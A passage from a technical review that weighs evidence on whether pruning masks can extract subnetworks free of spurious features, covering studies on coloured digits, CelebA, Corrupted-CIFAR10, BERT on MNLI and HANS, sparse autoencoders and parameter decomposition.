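The second row is the most interesting for the hypothesis because the flagged images had extra weight only during the search, and finetuning used the ordinary loss on biased data. Accuracy still rose by 7 points, so the mask seems to carry some information about which features to trust, and that information survives further training on biased data. Some of the 7 points could come from having a smaller network, so a random mask of the same sparsity would be a useful comparison.

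Pruning that ignored conflicting examples did not help on Corrupted-CIFAR10. GraSP, a standard method that prunes before training, removed 90% of connections and scored 44.2% with 5% conflicting examples, compared with 45.7% for the dense network. Pruning mattered more on the CelebA photographs, where accuracy for the worst group was 47.0% with ordinary training, 67.9% when the dense network was trained with the reweighting and alignment loss, and 79.3% when pruning was added.

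Park and colleagues also tried resetting the surviving weights to their initial values, as claim B requires. When they used their own loss to learn the mask, the reset subnetwork did considerably better than ordinary training, but finetuning from the trained weights did better still and took fewer steps. This suggests that the trained values are worth keeping along with the pattern of connections.

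None of these figures gives the accuracy of the masked network before finetuning, so they do not directly test claim A. The closest evidence is a plot of the last hidden layer's outputs for digits. The test images cluster by colour before pruning and by digit after pruning, with the weights unchanged.

### How good the guesses have to be

The search can tolerate many false positives. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 with 1% conflicting examples, the usual procedure flagged 75% of the 442 conflicting images, and 86% of the images it flagged were conflicting. Park and colleagues then replaced this procedure with an ordinary network stopped early in training. That network flagged 80% of the conflicting images, but only one in five of the images it flagged was conflicting (about 350, alongside about 1,400 aligned images). Test accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, still above the 28.0% from ordinary training.

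A bigger problem arises when a network fits its whole training set, because it then makes no mistakes from which to guess. *Out of Spuriousity* describes a test of the same method on networks that already fitted about 99% of their training images, so the test had to use earlier copies saved during training. It also used no labels of the spurious feature for tuning. The table gives accuracy for the worst group. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear beside many benign lesions and no malignant ones.

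| Method | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.7 | 34.4 | 74.9 |
| Debiased contrastive weight pruning | 73.2 | 45.1 | 66.4 |
| Last layer refitted on images chosen by clustering | 67.7 | 48.8 | 75.5 |
| Mask learned on images chosen by clustering | 89.7 | 75.1 | 82.5 |

On Waterbirds, debiased contrastive weight pruning did worse than ordinary training.

*Out of Spuriousity* introduces PruSC, the method in the last row. PruSC doesn't rely on classification mistakes, because it groups the training images by the outputs of the last hidden layer. On CelebA, eight clusters matched gender slightly better than they matched hair colour, even though training used only hair-colour labels. PruSC flags images whose class is rare in their cluster, such as a blond man in a cluster where at least 90% of the people are not blond. Around these images, it builds a class-balanced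 sample of about a tenth of the training data. It then learns a mask that breaks up the clusters, and finetunes on the sample. The third row refits only the last layer on the same sample and gains much less, so the choice of images doesn't explain the whole improvement.

The paper concludes from these results that a trained dense network contains a subnetwork that "uses only invariant features", but the evidence is too weak to support this. On Waterbirds, the worst group still scores 7 points below the average, and finetuning has changed the weights, so the final network is not a subnetwork of the original. The networks also started from ImageNet weights, which probably supplied much of their ability to recognize birds.

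### What a search with unbiased data can reach

In *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon and colleagues searched for subnetworks using unbiased data, which gives a baseline for judging how much the same kind of search loses by using biased data. They trained networks on 60,000 digits with misleading background colours and froze the weights. Their method, FFW, then used a second set of digits with random colours, 36,000 for learning the mask and 12,000 for deciding when to stop.

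The search starts from the full network and minimises the digit loss plus ten times a penalty. A small decoder with as many parameters as the network's output layer predicts the colour from the last hidden layer, and the penalty is the mutual information between this prediction and the true colour. The search therefore needs colour labels as well as unbiased images.

| Share of conflicting training examples | Dense network | Mask over single weights | Mask over whole units |
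|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.5 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| 0.5% | 74.2 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| 0.3% | 46.0 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 22.3 | 19.9 |

Since nobody retrained the weights, the first three rows are direct evidence for claim A. They also partly support the strong reading, that the module relies only on invariant features. With 1% conflicting examples, the decoder's accuracy on colour fell from 98.5% to 15.7%, where guessing gives 10%. The output layer is no larger than the decoder, so it probably can't extract much more colour information. But the mask and the decoder adapted to each other during the search, so a new decoder trained afterwards might recover more colour information.

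The last row also adds a missing control, a mask over single weights in a network that had apparently learned only colour. This mask reached only 22.3%, even though it was learned from 36,000 randomly coloured digits, so it failed to create a digit recogniser, just as the masks over whole units had.

Nahon and colleagues also searched copies of one network saved at different stages of training, with 1% conflicting examples. After ten batches, a sixtieth of a pass over the data, the network already fitted the colours perfectly, but the search found no usable digit features. It first found some after about one full pass. After ten passes, the dense network scored 16.7% and its subnetwork 46.4% on average, though this varied a lot between runs. The failure on the early copies is some of the best evidence that training creates the module. It is not conclusive, because the search started from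 the full network with a strong colour penalty, and so may have explored fewer masks than the searches that found subnetworks of random weights able to classify plain digits.

### Frozen weights and biased training images

De Moura Matos and colleagues' method, bias-invariant subnetwork extraction (BISE), also uses a mask and a colour decoder but does without the unbiased search set. It gives each filter or neuron one trainable number m, starting at zero, and keeps the unit if m is zero or more, with no random sampling. A temperature parameter halves every ten passes over the data, and as it falls, only units whose m is close to zero can still change. The search stops when the temperature drops below 0.001, which takes 100 passes.

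The main change is in the loss. If a share ρ of the training examples is aligned and there are C classes, an aligned example gets the weight

1/(Cρ)

and a conflicting one gets

(C − 1) / (C(1 − ρ))

For ten classes and 0.3% conflicting examples, these weights are 300 for the conflicting images and about 0.1 for the rest. The conflicting images then carry 90% of the total weight, the same share as in data with random colours. In effect, the search runs on balanced data, but nearly all the weight rests on a few images. A training set of 60,000 would contain 180 of them, two for each mismatched pair of digit and colour. The 240-bit mask is too small to memorise their labels, which take about 600 bits to store.

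The second term of the loss penalises colour information that a decoder can extract. In biased images, any feature that identifies the digit also predicts its usual colour, so the penalty could remove shape information as well. De Moura Matos and colleagues therefore propose computing this term only on conflicting images.

The next table gives accuracy on unbiased test data, except for CivilComments, where it gives worst-group accuracy. "Chosen" means the mask selected using an unbiased validation set, and "last" means the mask at the end of the search. The final column gives the share of weights removed or, for CivilComments, the share of maskable neurons removed.

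| Data and share of conflicting examples | Dense | Chosen mask | Last mask | Finetuned | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST, 1% | 88.9 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 98.1 | 21% |
| BiasedMNIST, 0.5% | 75.1 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 30% |
| BiasedMNIST, 0.3% | 66.1 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 95.9 | 35% |
| BiasedMNIST, 0.1% | 10.0 | 15.7 | 14.7 | 60.5 | 86% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 76.5 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 68% |
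| CivilComments | 59.6 | 80.4 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 26% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 5% | 47.2 | – | 55.4 | 57.2 | 82% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 2% | 33.4 | – | 42.8 | 50.5 | 90% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 1% | 26.9 | – | 23.1 | 42.4 | 92% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 0.5% | 22.0 | – | 21.9 | 34.2 | 78% |
| Digits with two colours, 1% and 5% | 58.2 | – | 60.3 | 70.6 | 17% |

On digits with 0.3% conflicting examples, deleting filters raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.8%. Choosing the mask on validation data contributed 2.5 of those 24.7 points, and on CelebA it made no real difference. On CivilComments it contributed 12.5 points of the 20.8-point gain, so most of that gain depended on data that someone with only a biased training set would not have.

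In an ablation on digits with 1% conflicting examples, the chosen mask reached 91.9% accuracy with neither the reweighting nor the penalty in the loss, 96.0% with reweighting alone, 91.1% with the penalty alone, and 96.1% with both. The penalty made the subnetwork smaller but did almost nothing for accuracy, so nearly all the useful information comes from the conflicting examples. Even with neither term, the mask beat the dense network's 88.9%, perhaps because choosing it on the validation set yielded a good one.

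FFW is a useful comparison because it has a colour penalty but no reweighting. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran it on the biased training set, it scored 80.6%, worse than the dense network. Ordinary pruning also lowered accuracy, quickly when they removed filters at random and more slowly when they removed those with the smallest weights. Removing filters in order of their learned m values raised accuracy, which peaked when they had removed about as many filters as the search had chosen to remove.

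The evidence for the strong reading is weaker here than when the search data are unbiased. A new decoder, trained on randomly coloured digits, recovered the background colour 97.6% of the time from the dense network and 82.1% from the subnetwork. Most of the colour information therefore still reaches the subnetwork's last hidden layer. The output may not depend on this information, but showing that would require a swap test.

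### Why the search fails on some data

On Corrupted-CIFAR10, the subnetworks were no better than the dense networks when 1% or fewer of the examples were conflicting. At 1%, the three runs had a standard deviation of 11 points, so the search was unstable and may sometimes have worked.

Nahon and colleagues did find better subnetworks on the same kind of data when they used unbiased images to search networks of the same design, with masks over whole units. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 52.0% when 0.5% of the training examples were conflicting, and from 23.9% to 57.9% when 1% were. They removed only a few per cent of the weights, so the masking is unlikely to have created a photograph classifier that wasn't already there. On this evidence, claim A holds for these networks and claim C fails.

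Memorisation is a possible reason, because the search uses the same conflicting images that the network trained on. If a large network has memorised a few hundred of them, it already labels them correctly, so giving them more weight has little effect. New conflicting images would reveal the network's mistakes. A simple test would be to hold out half of the conflicting images from training and use them only for the search.

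On digits with 0.1% conflicting examples, the problem seems to lie in the network itself, since the unbiased search failed as well. Shape was learnable from the training data, but the network had not learned it through ordinary training. In the comparison by Nahon and colleagues, BCon+BBal, a method that trains the whole network with a contrastive loss, reached 94.0% with the same share of conflicting examples. This also explains how finetuning could raise the subnetwork of De Moura Matos and colleagues from 15.7% to 60.5%, since finetuning used the reweighted loss and could teach the network something new. We can't tell whether pruning helped at all without the same finetuning of the dense network.

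With two background colours, the search raised accuracy only from 5.2% to 7.7% on test images where both colours conflict with the digit. In the training images, the left colour conflicted with the digit 1% of the time and the right colour 5%. If the two are independent, both conflict in 0.05% of images, about 30 out of 60,000, and only those images are evidence that neither colour is reliable. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate interacting spurious features by pruning alone.

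### Are these modules sparse?

The hypothesis concerns sparse subnetworks, but the digit modules that De Moura Matos and colleagues found keep 65 to 79% of the weights. Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets for plain MNIST kept 14 to 21%. The masks also delete a smaller share of the filters than of the weights, because deleting a filter removes both its incoming and its outgoing weights. If the deletions were spread evenly across layers, removing 21 to 35% of the weights would take only about 27 to 47 of the 240 filters. It is more natural to describe such a module as the original network with some harmful parts removed than as a sparse subnetwork.

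Nahon and colleagues removed 36 to 47% of the weights on digits. Park and colleagues removed over 90% on Corrupted-CIFAR10, but their subnetworks needed finetuning. De Moura Matos and colleagues removed 68% on CelebA, and their module is the clearest case of a fairly sparse subnetwork that works with its trained weights.

A sparser module could exist even though the results show low sparsity. The loss used by De Moura Matos and colleagues doesn't penalize the number of units, so filters that make no difference can stay. When they removed more filters in the learned order, the advantage over the dense network disappeared, but that order came from a search that didn't penalize extra units. A search for the smallest adequate module would add such a penalty and increase it until accuracy on conflicting images begins to fall.

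The share of the network that the mask removes is also a poor guide to the mask's quality. On BiasedMNIST, this share rises from 21% to 35% as conflicting examples become rarer, then jumps to 86% where the search fails. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, it is highest, at 92%, in one of the two cases without a gain.

### What "biased data alone" means

Every successful search so far used some information beyond images and class labels, or an assumption in its place.

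| Method | Images for learning the mask | Source of information about the spurious feature | Data for choosing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular risk minimisation | Biased | None | None required |
| Park and colleagues | Biased | Guesses from a biased network's mistakes | Best unbiased accuracy, at least for face photographs |
| *Out of Spuriousity* | Biased | Guesses from clusters | No spurious labels |
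| Nahon and colleagues | Unbiased | True labels | Unbiased validation set |
| De Moura Matos and colleagues, main version | Biased | True labels | Unbiased validation set, or none for the last mask |
| De Moura Matos and colleagues, second version | Biased | Guesses from a briefly trained network | Unbiased validation set, or none for the last mask |

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) sorts methods against spurious features by whether they use labels for those features. Supervised methods have these labels for the training data, semi-supervised methods have a few in a held-out set, and unsupervised methods have none. The paper's own method is unsupervised and resembles a mask over the last hidden layer. For each class, it compares a neuron's median activation on misclassified and correctly classified examples. If the median is higher on the misclassified examples, it sets the neuron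 to zero. It then refits the output layer. For example, a neuron that responds to water would be active on land birds photographed over water, which the network often misclassifies, and inactive on most other land birds.

The middle category is easy to overlook because its methods avoid spurious labels in training but still use them for tuning. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that such methods still need labelled validation data to specify which spurious feature to address. Even Park and colleagues, who guess their training labels, set the extra weight during finetuning to 10, 30, 50 or 80 according to the true share of conflicting digits.

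A validation set from the same biased source is a poor substitute for unbiased data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods when the validation data were small and contained the same correlation as the training data. They found that model selection was unreliable because few examples conflicted with the correlation. They also tried to recover the missing labels by clustering maps of the image regions behind each prediction, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. If 0.3% of 10,000 validation images conflict with the correlation, an accuracy of 80% on those 30 images has a standard error of 7 points, which is too large to choose between masks whose accuracies differ by two or three points.

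The second version of De Moura Matos and colleagues' method, with the last mask, comes closest to using biased data alone. It guesses the spurious labels with a helper network trained for only one pass over the data. On digits, the last masks scored 95.4%, 90.6% and 90.0% with 1%, 0.5% and 0.3% conflicting examples, about as well as with true labels. This is less surprising because networks learn the colours early, so after one pass the helper's predictions nearly match the colours. On CelebA, the last mask scored 85.1%, compared with 76.5% for the dense network, though this is an average over the three best runs.

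These results support claim C for digits, and more tentatively for CelebA, on the assumption that networks learn the spurious feature first. The training images can't confirm that assumption. With clean labels they contain a hint, since shape fits every digit and colour only 99% of them. In the two-class digits with flipped labels, colour fits better than shape, and nothing in the pooled data indicates that colour will change. For this reason, *ZIN* (2022), which studies how to learn invariant features from data not divided into environments, uses additional information about the examples. It warns that inferring the division by giving each example its own free weight may fail to identify the invariant features.

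Label errors could distort the guesses in a similar way. Suppose 1% of 60,000 digits conflict and another 5% have wrong labels. A helper that uses only colour would get nearly all of both groups wrong, so about five in six of its mistakes would come from wrong labels. The search would give most of its extra weight to these mislabelled images. This would harm the mask more than the false alarms did on Corrupted-CIFAR10, where the flagged images had correct labels. Checking a few dozen flagged images by hand would reveal the problem and show which feature the helper had learned.

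## Language models and units other than single weights

Most of the successful searches so far were on images. The main exception was the mask for CivilComments, and most of its gain came from the unbiased data used to choose it. Researchers have studied masks in more detail on another text task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On this task, a network may need the spurious feature to compute the invariant one.

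### Word overlap and entailment

In MNLI (introduced earlier as MultiNLI), when the two sentences in a pair share many words, the first usually entails the second, so a network can do well by checking for shared words. This strategy fails on the HANS test set. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor", although the words are the same. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The actor ran" either.

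Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so a network that always predicts entailment when the words overlap scores 50%. Some studies report accuracy only on the pairs that are not entailments, where the same network would score 0%. Word overlap is a matter of degree, so the share of MNLI examples whose labels conflict with it depends on how much overlap one counts as high.

### Masks over BERT's weights

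Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI, froze it, and learned masks over the 84 million weights in its main layers. They used the same biased sentence pairs to search for the masks. To steer the search away from word overlap, they first trained a small linear classifier on overlap measures alone, such as the percentage of the second sentence's words that appear in the first. The search then used a product-of-experts loss, which multiplies the linear classifier's probability for each class by the masked BERT's, rescales the products to add up to one, and applies the usual loss to the result.

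Suppose the overlap classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the other two classes 0.05 each, while the masked network gives all three classes equal probability. The combined probabilities are then the same as the overlap classifier's. The loss is only 0.11 if the pair is an entailment, which leaves little for the search to reduce, but 3.0 if the pair is a contradiction. Pairs that the overlap classifier gets wrong therefore have the most influence on the mask.

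With up to 70% of BERT's weights removed, these masks raised accuracy on HANS while keeping at least 95% of the dense network's accuracy on MNLI. Liu and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-base and BERT-large. The table compares the masks with retraining the whole network on the product-of-experts loss.

| Network | RoBERTa, MNLI | RoBERTa, HANS | BERT-large, MNLI | BERT-large, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
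| Dense, ordinary fine-tuning | 87.1 | 68.3 | 86.8 | 69.4 |
| Dense, product-of-experts loss | 86.6 | 76.2 | 86.3 | 76.3 |
| Frozen weights, 50% removed | 85.4 | 75.2 | 85.5 | 75.4 |

Deleting weights gave almost nine tenths of the gain from retraining. This supports the weak reading of claim A, that some mask over the trained weights does better when the correlation no longer holds. It doesn't support the strong reading, because 75% accuracy is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. With 70% of the weights removed, accuracy on HANS fell to 68.6% for RoBERTa and 60.2% for BERT-large, though some of the BERT-large runs failed. Increasing the sparsity gradually during the search raised accuracy to 72.0% for RoBERTa and 70.2% for BERT-large.

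Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, identified easy examples with a weak model, such as a copy of BERT trained on only 2,000 pairs, instead of using the overlap measures. They gave those examples less weight in the search. They also tested reliance on negation, another spurious feature of MNLI, using entailed pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word.

| Network | MNLI | HANS | Entailed pairs with negation |
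|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.4 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.2 | 64.2 | 77.9 |
| Dense, retrained using the weak model | 81.0 | 67.1 | 74.8 |
| Mask, using the weak model | 81.9 | 68.7 | 75.6 |
| Mask, using a model that sees only the second sentence | 82.9 | 64.3 | 79.0 |

The mask that did best on HANS lost three points on the pairs with negation. Reliance on negation may have grown as reliance on overlap shrank, much as the masks for digits with two colours shifted reliance from one colour to the other. The last mask gained slightly on negation but did little on HANS. So each mask seems to reduce reliance on one spurious feature, and neither yields a module that uses only invariant features. On two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and checking facts, the masks changed accuracy on the corresponding test sets by about a point or less.

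### An oracle search in BERT

Liu and colleagues also ran an oracle search, adding 30,000 HANS training pairs to the search data. The fine-tuned network, with 20 to 70% of its weights removed, scored nearly 100% on HANS and almost matched the dense network on MNLI. They conclude that a biased BERT contains "almost unbiased" subnetworks.

A control experiment in the same paper weakens this conclusion. Masks learned the same way on pretrained BERT, which had not been trained on MNLI, also scored very highly on HANS. A mask that removes half of 84 million weights can hold about 84 million bits, while the labels of the added pairs amount to 30,000 bits. The HANS training and test pairs also share a limited set of sentence patterns. The mask search may therefore have created much of the HANS solution instead of finding it in the fine-tuned model.

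Searches without HANS data give better evidence that fine-tuning helped. At 70% sparsity, masks over the original BERT learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy than masks over the fine-tuned network, especially on HANS. About 55% of the usual fine-tuning removed most of the difference. With less than half of the weights removed, however, masks over the original BERT did about as well as a dense network fine-tuned with the product-of-experts loss. Much of what these subnetworks use must therefore come from BERT's pretraining on general text.

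Another of their experiments bears on claim B, that the structure generalises better when retrained. They took a mask from the oracle search, reset the surviving weights to their values before fine-tuning, and trained the subnetwork on MNLI with the ordinary loss. With half of the weights removed, it scored nearly 90% on HANS. The mask had carried information about HANS into the subnetwork, and that information survived training on biased data. But the mask could have encoded HANS's sentence patterns before that training began, so the result doesn't show that the dense network had learned a separate way of judging entailment.

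### Attention heads shared by good and bad subnetworks

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether subnetworks that generalise use different parts of BERT from those that don't. Their masks acted on units larger than single weights: whole feed-forward layers and BERT's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The search minimised the difference between the subnetwork's predictions and the dense network's, and did not discourage reliance on word overlap. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

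With half of the units removed, all 12 subnetworks came within about three points of the dense network on MNLI, but they differed widely on HANS. For sentences of the form "If the artist slept, the actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the dense network. The subnetwork that reached 50.2% scored only 19.5% on pairs with subject and object swapped, where the dense network scored 86.7%. With 70% of the units removed, the subnetworks still scored 74 to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the HANS pairs that are not entailments.

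Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, appeared in every subnetwork at both levels of sparsity. Twelve random subnetworks that each keep 30% of the heads would share fewer than one head in ten thousand. Four of the nine heads mostly link words that occur in both sentences, so they seem to detect word overlap. The same nine also appeared in subnetworks of the network saved just before it began to generalise to HANS.

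If these heads only implemented the misleading strategy, removing them should improve performance on HANS. The table shows the results of Bhaskar and colleagues removing them from the dense network. The last two columns cover pairs that are not entailments.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.4 |
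| One outside the core, on average | 83.2 | 86.2 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 12.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 38.7 |
| Three core heads from layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

Removing three heads that respond to overlap left MNLI accuracy almost intact but destroyed the network's ability to recognise a swapped subject and object. This makes sense because, to notice that the doctor and the president have changed places, the network must match each word with its counterpart in the other sentence, which is also how it detects overlap. Later heads apparently use these matches to determine who did what to whom.

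This counts against a separate module for the invariant feature. A network can in principle recognise a digit 3 without computing its colour. Qiu and colleagues found largely separate units for the two features in controlled tasks, but there the features came from different inputs. In BERT, the computation that generalises includes the one that doesn't. As BERT learned to generalise, the smallest subnetwork that matched its performance on HANS also grew. A switch from a spurious module to a sparse invariant one would have made that subnetwork shrink.

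A module could still exist in a weaker sense if the output depends on matched words only through the comparison of their roles, with no direct route from overlap to the answer. A mask over whole heads can't cut a direct route without removing the head, but a mask over single weights might. This could explain why Liu and colleagues improved accuracy on HANS by deleting weights, while Bhaskar and colleagues found no subnetwork that generalised as well as the dense network with more than 30% of its units removed. The searches also had different goals. A search for a subnetwork that imitates the dense network doesn't favour dropping overlap, so its failure to find a better subnetwork doesn't prove that none exists.

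The results for RoBERTa were similar. Those for GPT-2 were less clear, because its sparser subnetworks did better on average on the one HANS pattern of this kind that Bhaskar and colleagues tested. They also warn that models with seven billion or more weights may learn to generalise differently. All the models in these mask studies are tiny by 2026 standards.

### Three features in two neurons

A network may store two features in a form that masks can't separate, even when one isn't built from the other. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so several features share each neuron. This works because most features are absent from most inputs and therefore rarely interfere with one another.

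Suppose two neurons represent three features of a digit. A curved stroke sets the neurons to (0.71, 0.71), green ink to (−0.97, 0.26) and a straight stroke to (0.26, −0.97). Plotted as arrows on a plane, the three features are 120 degrees apart. When several features are present, their values add up. An output unit for the digit 3 should respond to the curve, but training on green 3s has given it the weights −0.26 and 0.97, so it responds equally to curves and to green. The table shows its response to each feature under every mask that keeps at least one weight, and after a change that masks can't make.

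| Weights of the output unit | Curve | Green | Straight stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.26 and 0.97, as trained | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0 and 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.25 | −0.93 |
| −0.26 and 0 | −0.18 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| 0.26 and 0.97, sign changed | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |

Deleting the first weight halves the response to green. Removing the response completely would require changing that weight from −0.26 to 0.26, but a mask can only set it to zero. The best mask therefore only reduces the unit's reliance on colour, which would satisfy the weak reading of claim A but not the strong one.

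In the earlier linear model with two mixed inputs, using the sum and difference of the inputs would have separated the two features. That isn't possible here, because with only two neurons, three features can't each have a direction that the other two don't affect. A mask might still remove colour earlier in the network, before it shares neurons with shape. Masks have succeeded on coloured digits, which suggests that this, or something close to it, sometimes happens.

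### What a lottery ticket preserves

If features share neurons, deleting one weight can change how a neuron responds to all of them. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. The networks learned logical formulas that are true whenever all four inputs in at least one of several groups are on. An extra layer first mixed the inputs together, and the researchers pruned only the layer after it. If C₀ is the mixing matrix and W₁ the matrix of prunable weights, the product

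C₁ = W₁C₀

shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original input. Every entry of C₁ is a sum over many weights, so deleting one weight can make a neuron depend on an input that it used to ignore, much as it increased reliance on the spurious feature in the linear model with two mixed inputs.

In one run, the trained dense network had an accuracy of 97.8%. Keeping only the largest quarter of the weights in W₁ reduced this to 72.5%. With the same mask applied to its initial weights, the network scored 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% after. The mask therefore harmed the trained network but selected a structure that retrained well. Here a version of claim B holds and claim A fails, although these accuracies are for ordinary test data.

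Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a lottery ticket is a set of places in C₁ that already resemble the patterns needed to detect the groups. Several different masks can realise the same set. They compared masks derived from a trained network with random masks, each removing half of the weights in W₁. After retraining from the initial weights, the networks with derived masks scored 76.7% and those with random masks 73.6%, while the dense network scored 77.1%. Both kinds of mask left about 37% of all places close to a useful pattern at the start. Among the places where the dense network eventually formed its patterns, 67% were close to a useful pattern at the start with derived masks, compared with 46% with random masks.

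The tests of claim B on coloured digits lacked this comparison. Here, the learned mask carries information that a random one doesn't. But the formulas contain no spurious features, so the result can't show whether a mask would favour invariant ones. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

### Deleting features instead of neurons

In the example with two neurons, subtracting green's values removes it exactly. A green curve sets the neurons to (−0.26, 0.97), and subtracting green's values, (−0.97, 0.26), leaves (0.71, 0.71), the values for a curve alone. This requires knowing each feature's direction and the amount present. A sparse autoencoder estimates both. It is a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list.

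Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to remove spurious features from a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its biased training data.
2. Have a person inspect the text on which each feature is active and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
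3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The first step uses the gradient of the loss to estimate the effect of deleting a feature. Because the gradient at a single point can give a misleading estimate, Marks and colleagues averaged it over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

They tested SHIFT using a training set of short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Of the 67 features that mattered most, they judged 55 to be irrelevant, such as one that promotes words associated with women. In the table, the gender column shows how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% means no relation.

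| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features deleted, chosen by a person | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

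Deleting features removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender, and the reliance did not return after further training on data in which gender perfectly predicted the label. This strongly supports a version of claim A in which the units are features. It is also the clearest success without conflicting examples, although Pythia had already learned about professions from general text, whereas the digit networks were trained from scratch.

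Deleting neurons had a much smaller effect, even though the neurons were chosen using gender labels from balanced data. Superposition would explain this. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to masks because it fixed the number of deleted neurons at 55, and a learned mask could have removed more neurons or chosen a better combination of them.

SHIFT replaces unbiased data with human judgement, which has its own limits. A person can easily see that a feature for women's names is irrelevant to profession. The overlap detectors in BERT would be a harder case, because they look relevant to entailment and deleting them could do as much damage as deleting the heuristic core. The autoencoders also left 1 to 15% of the variation in activations unexplained, and spurious information could remain there.

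### Splitting the weights into components

Sparse autoencoders describe what a layer represents without showing which weights compute it. Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Component c measures how strongly the incoming activations point in the direction v_c and writes the result in the direction u_c. There can be more components than neurons, so the method can represent computations in superposition. Each weight is a sum of contributions from many components, so removing one component can change a weight by any amount, whereas a mask can only delete the weight.

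The method also learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. In training, it multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, so a component with g = 0.2 can shrink to a fifth of its size. The network's output has to stay the same while a penalty pushes every g towards zero, which leaves a small set of necessary components for each input. Modular introspection instead learns one mask for a stated function. Bushnaq and colleagues used their method to recover the known mechanisms of toy networks.

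They did not test the method on spurious features. In the two-neuron example, the output unit's weights are the sum of a part that detects curves (0.71, 0.71) and a part that detects green (−0.97, 0.26). Removing the second part raises the response to a curve from 0.5 to 1, but the response to green becomes −0.5 instead of zero. The output is then 0.5 for a green curve and 1 for an uncoloured one, so it still depends on colour. Even if the decomposition were correct, a swap test would be needed after removing a part.

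Two successors from 2026 moved the approach to language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a whole small language model and adds adversarial removal, which searches for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant components. According to the team's post, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) carried, the findings cast "some doubt" on the faithfulness of subnetworks found by most other methods. For learned masks, this doubt would mainly affect claims about where a network computes something, because a module that works once isolated still satisfies claim A, whether or not the dense network uses it.

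Decomposition doesn't remove the need for conflicting examples. The online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the method may be unable to separate circuits that the network always uses together. If every 3 were green, the circuits for the shape and the colour could end up in one component.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each weight component to a feature of the activations, which makes the method practical for larger models. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest with eight billion weights. To test whether the components were interpretable, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out from five texts, four on which one component was active and one from a different component. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model picked correctly 62% of the time with their components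 and 20% of the time, the rate for guessing, with components from the adversarial method. Their experiments test interpretability and editing, but not reliance on spurious features.

### Networks trained with very few weights

Another option is to train a network in which a mask over single weights is more likely to work. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

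For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched these models with a mask over neurons and other small units, much as modular introspection does. The resulting subnetworks had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting such a subnetwork severely damaged performance on its task. The subnetwork for choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark has only nine connections.

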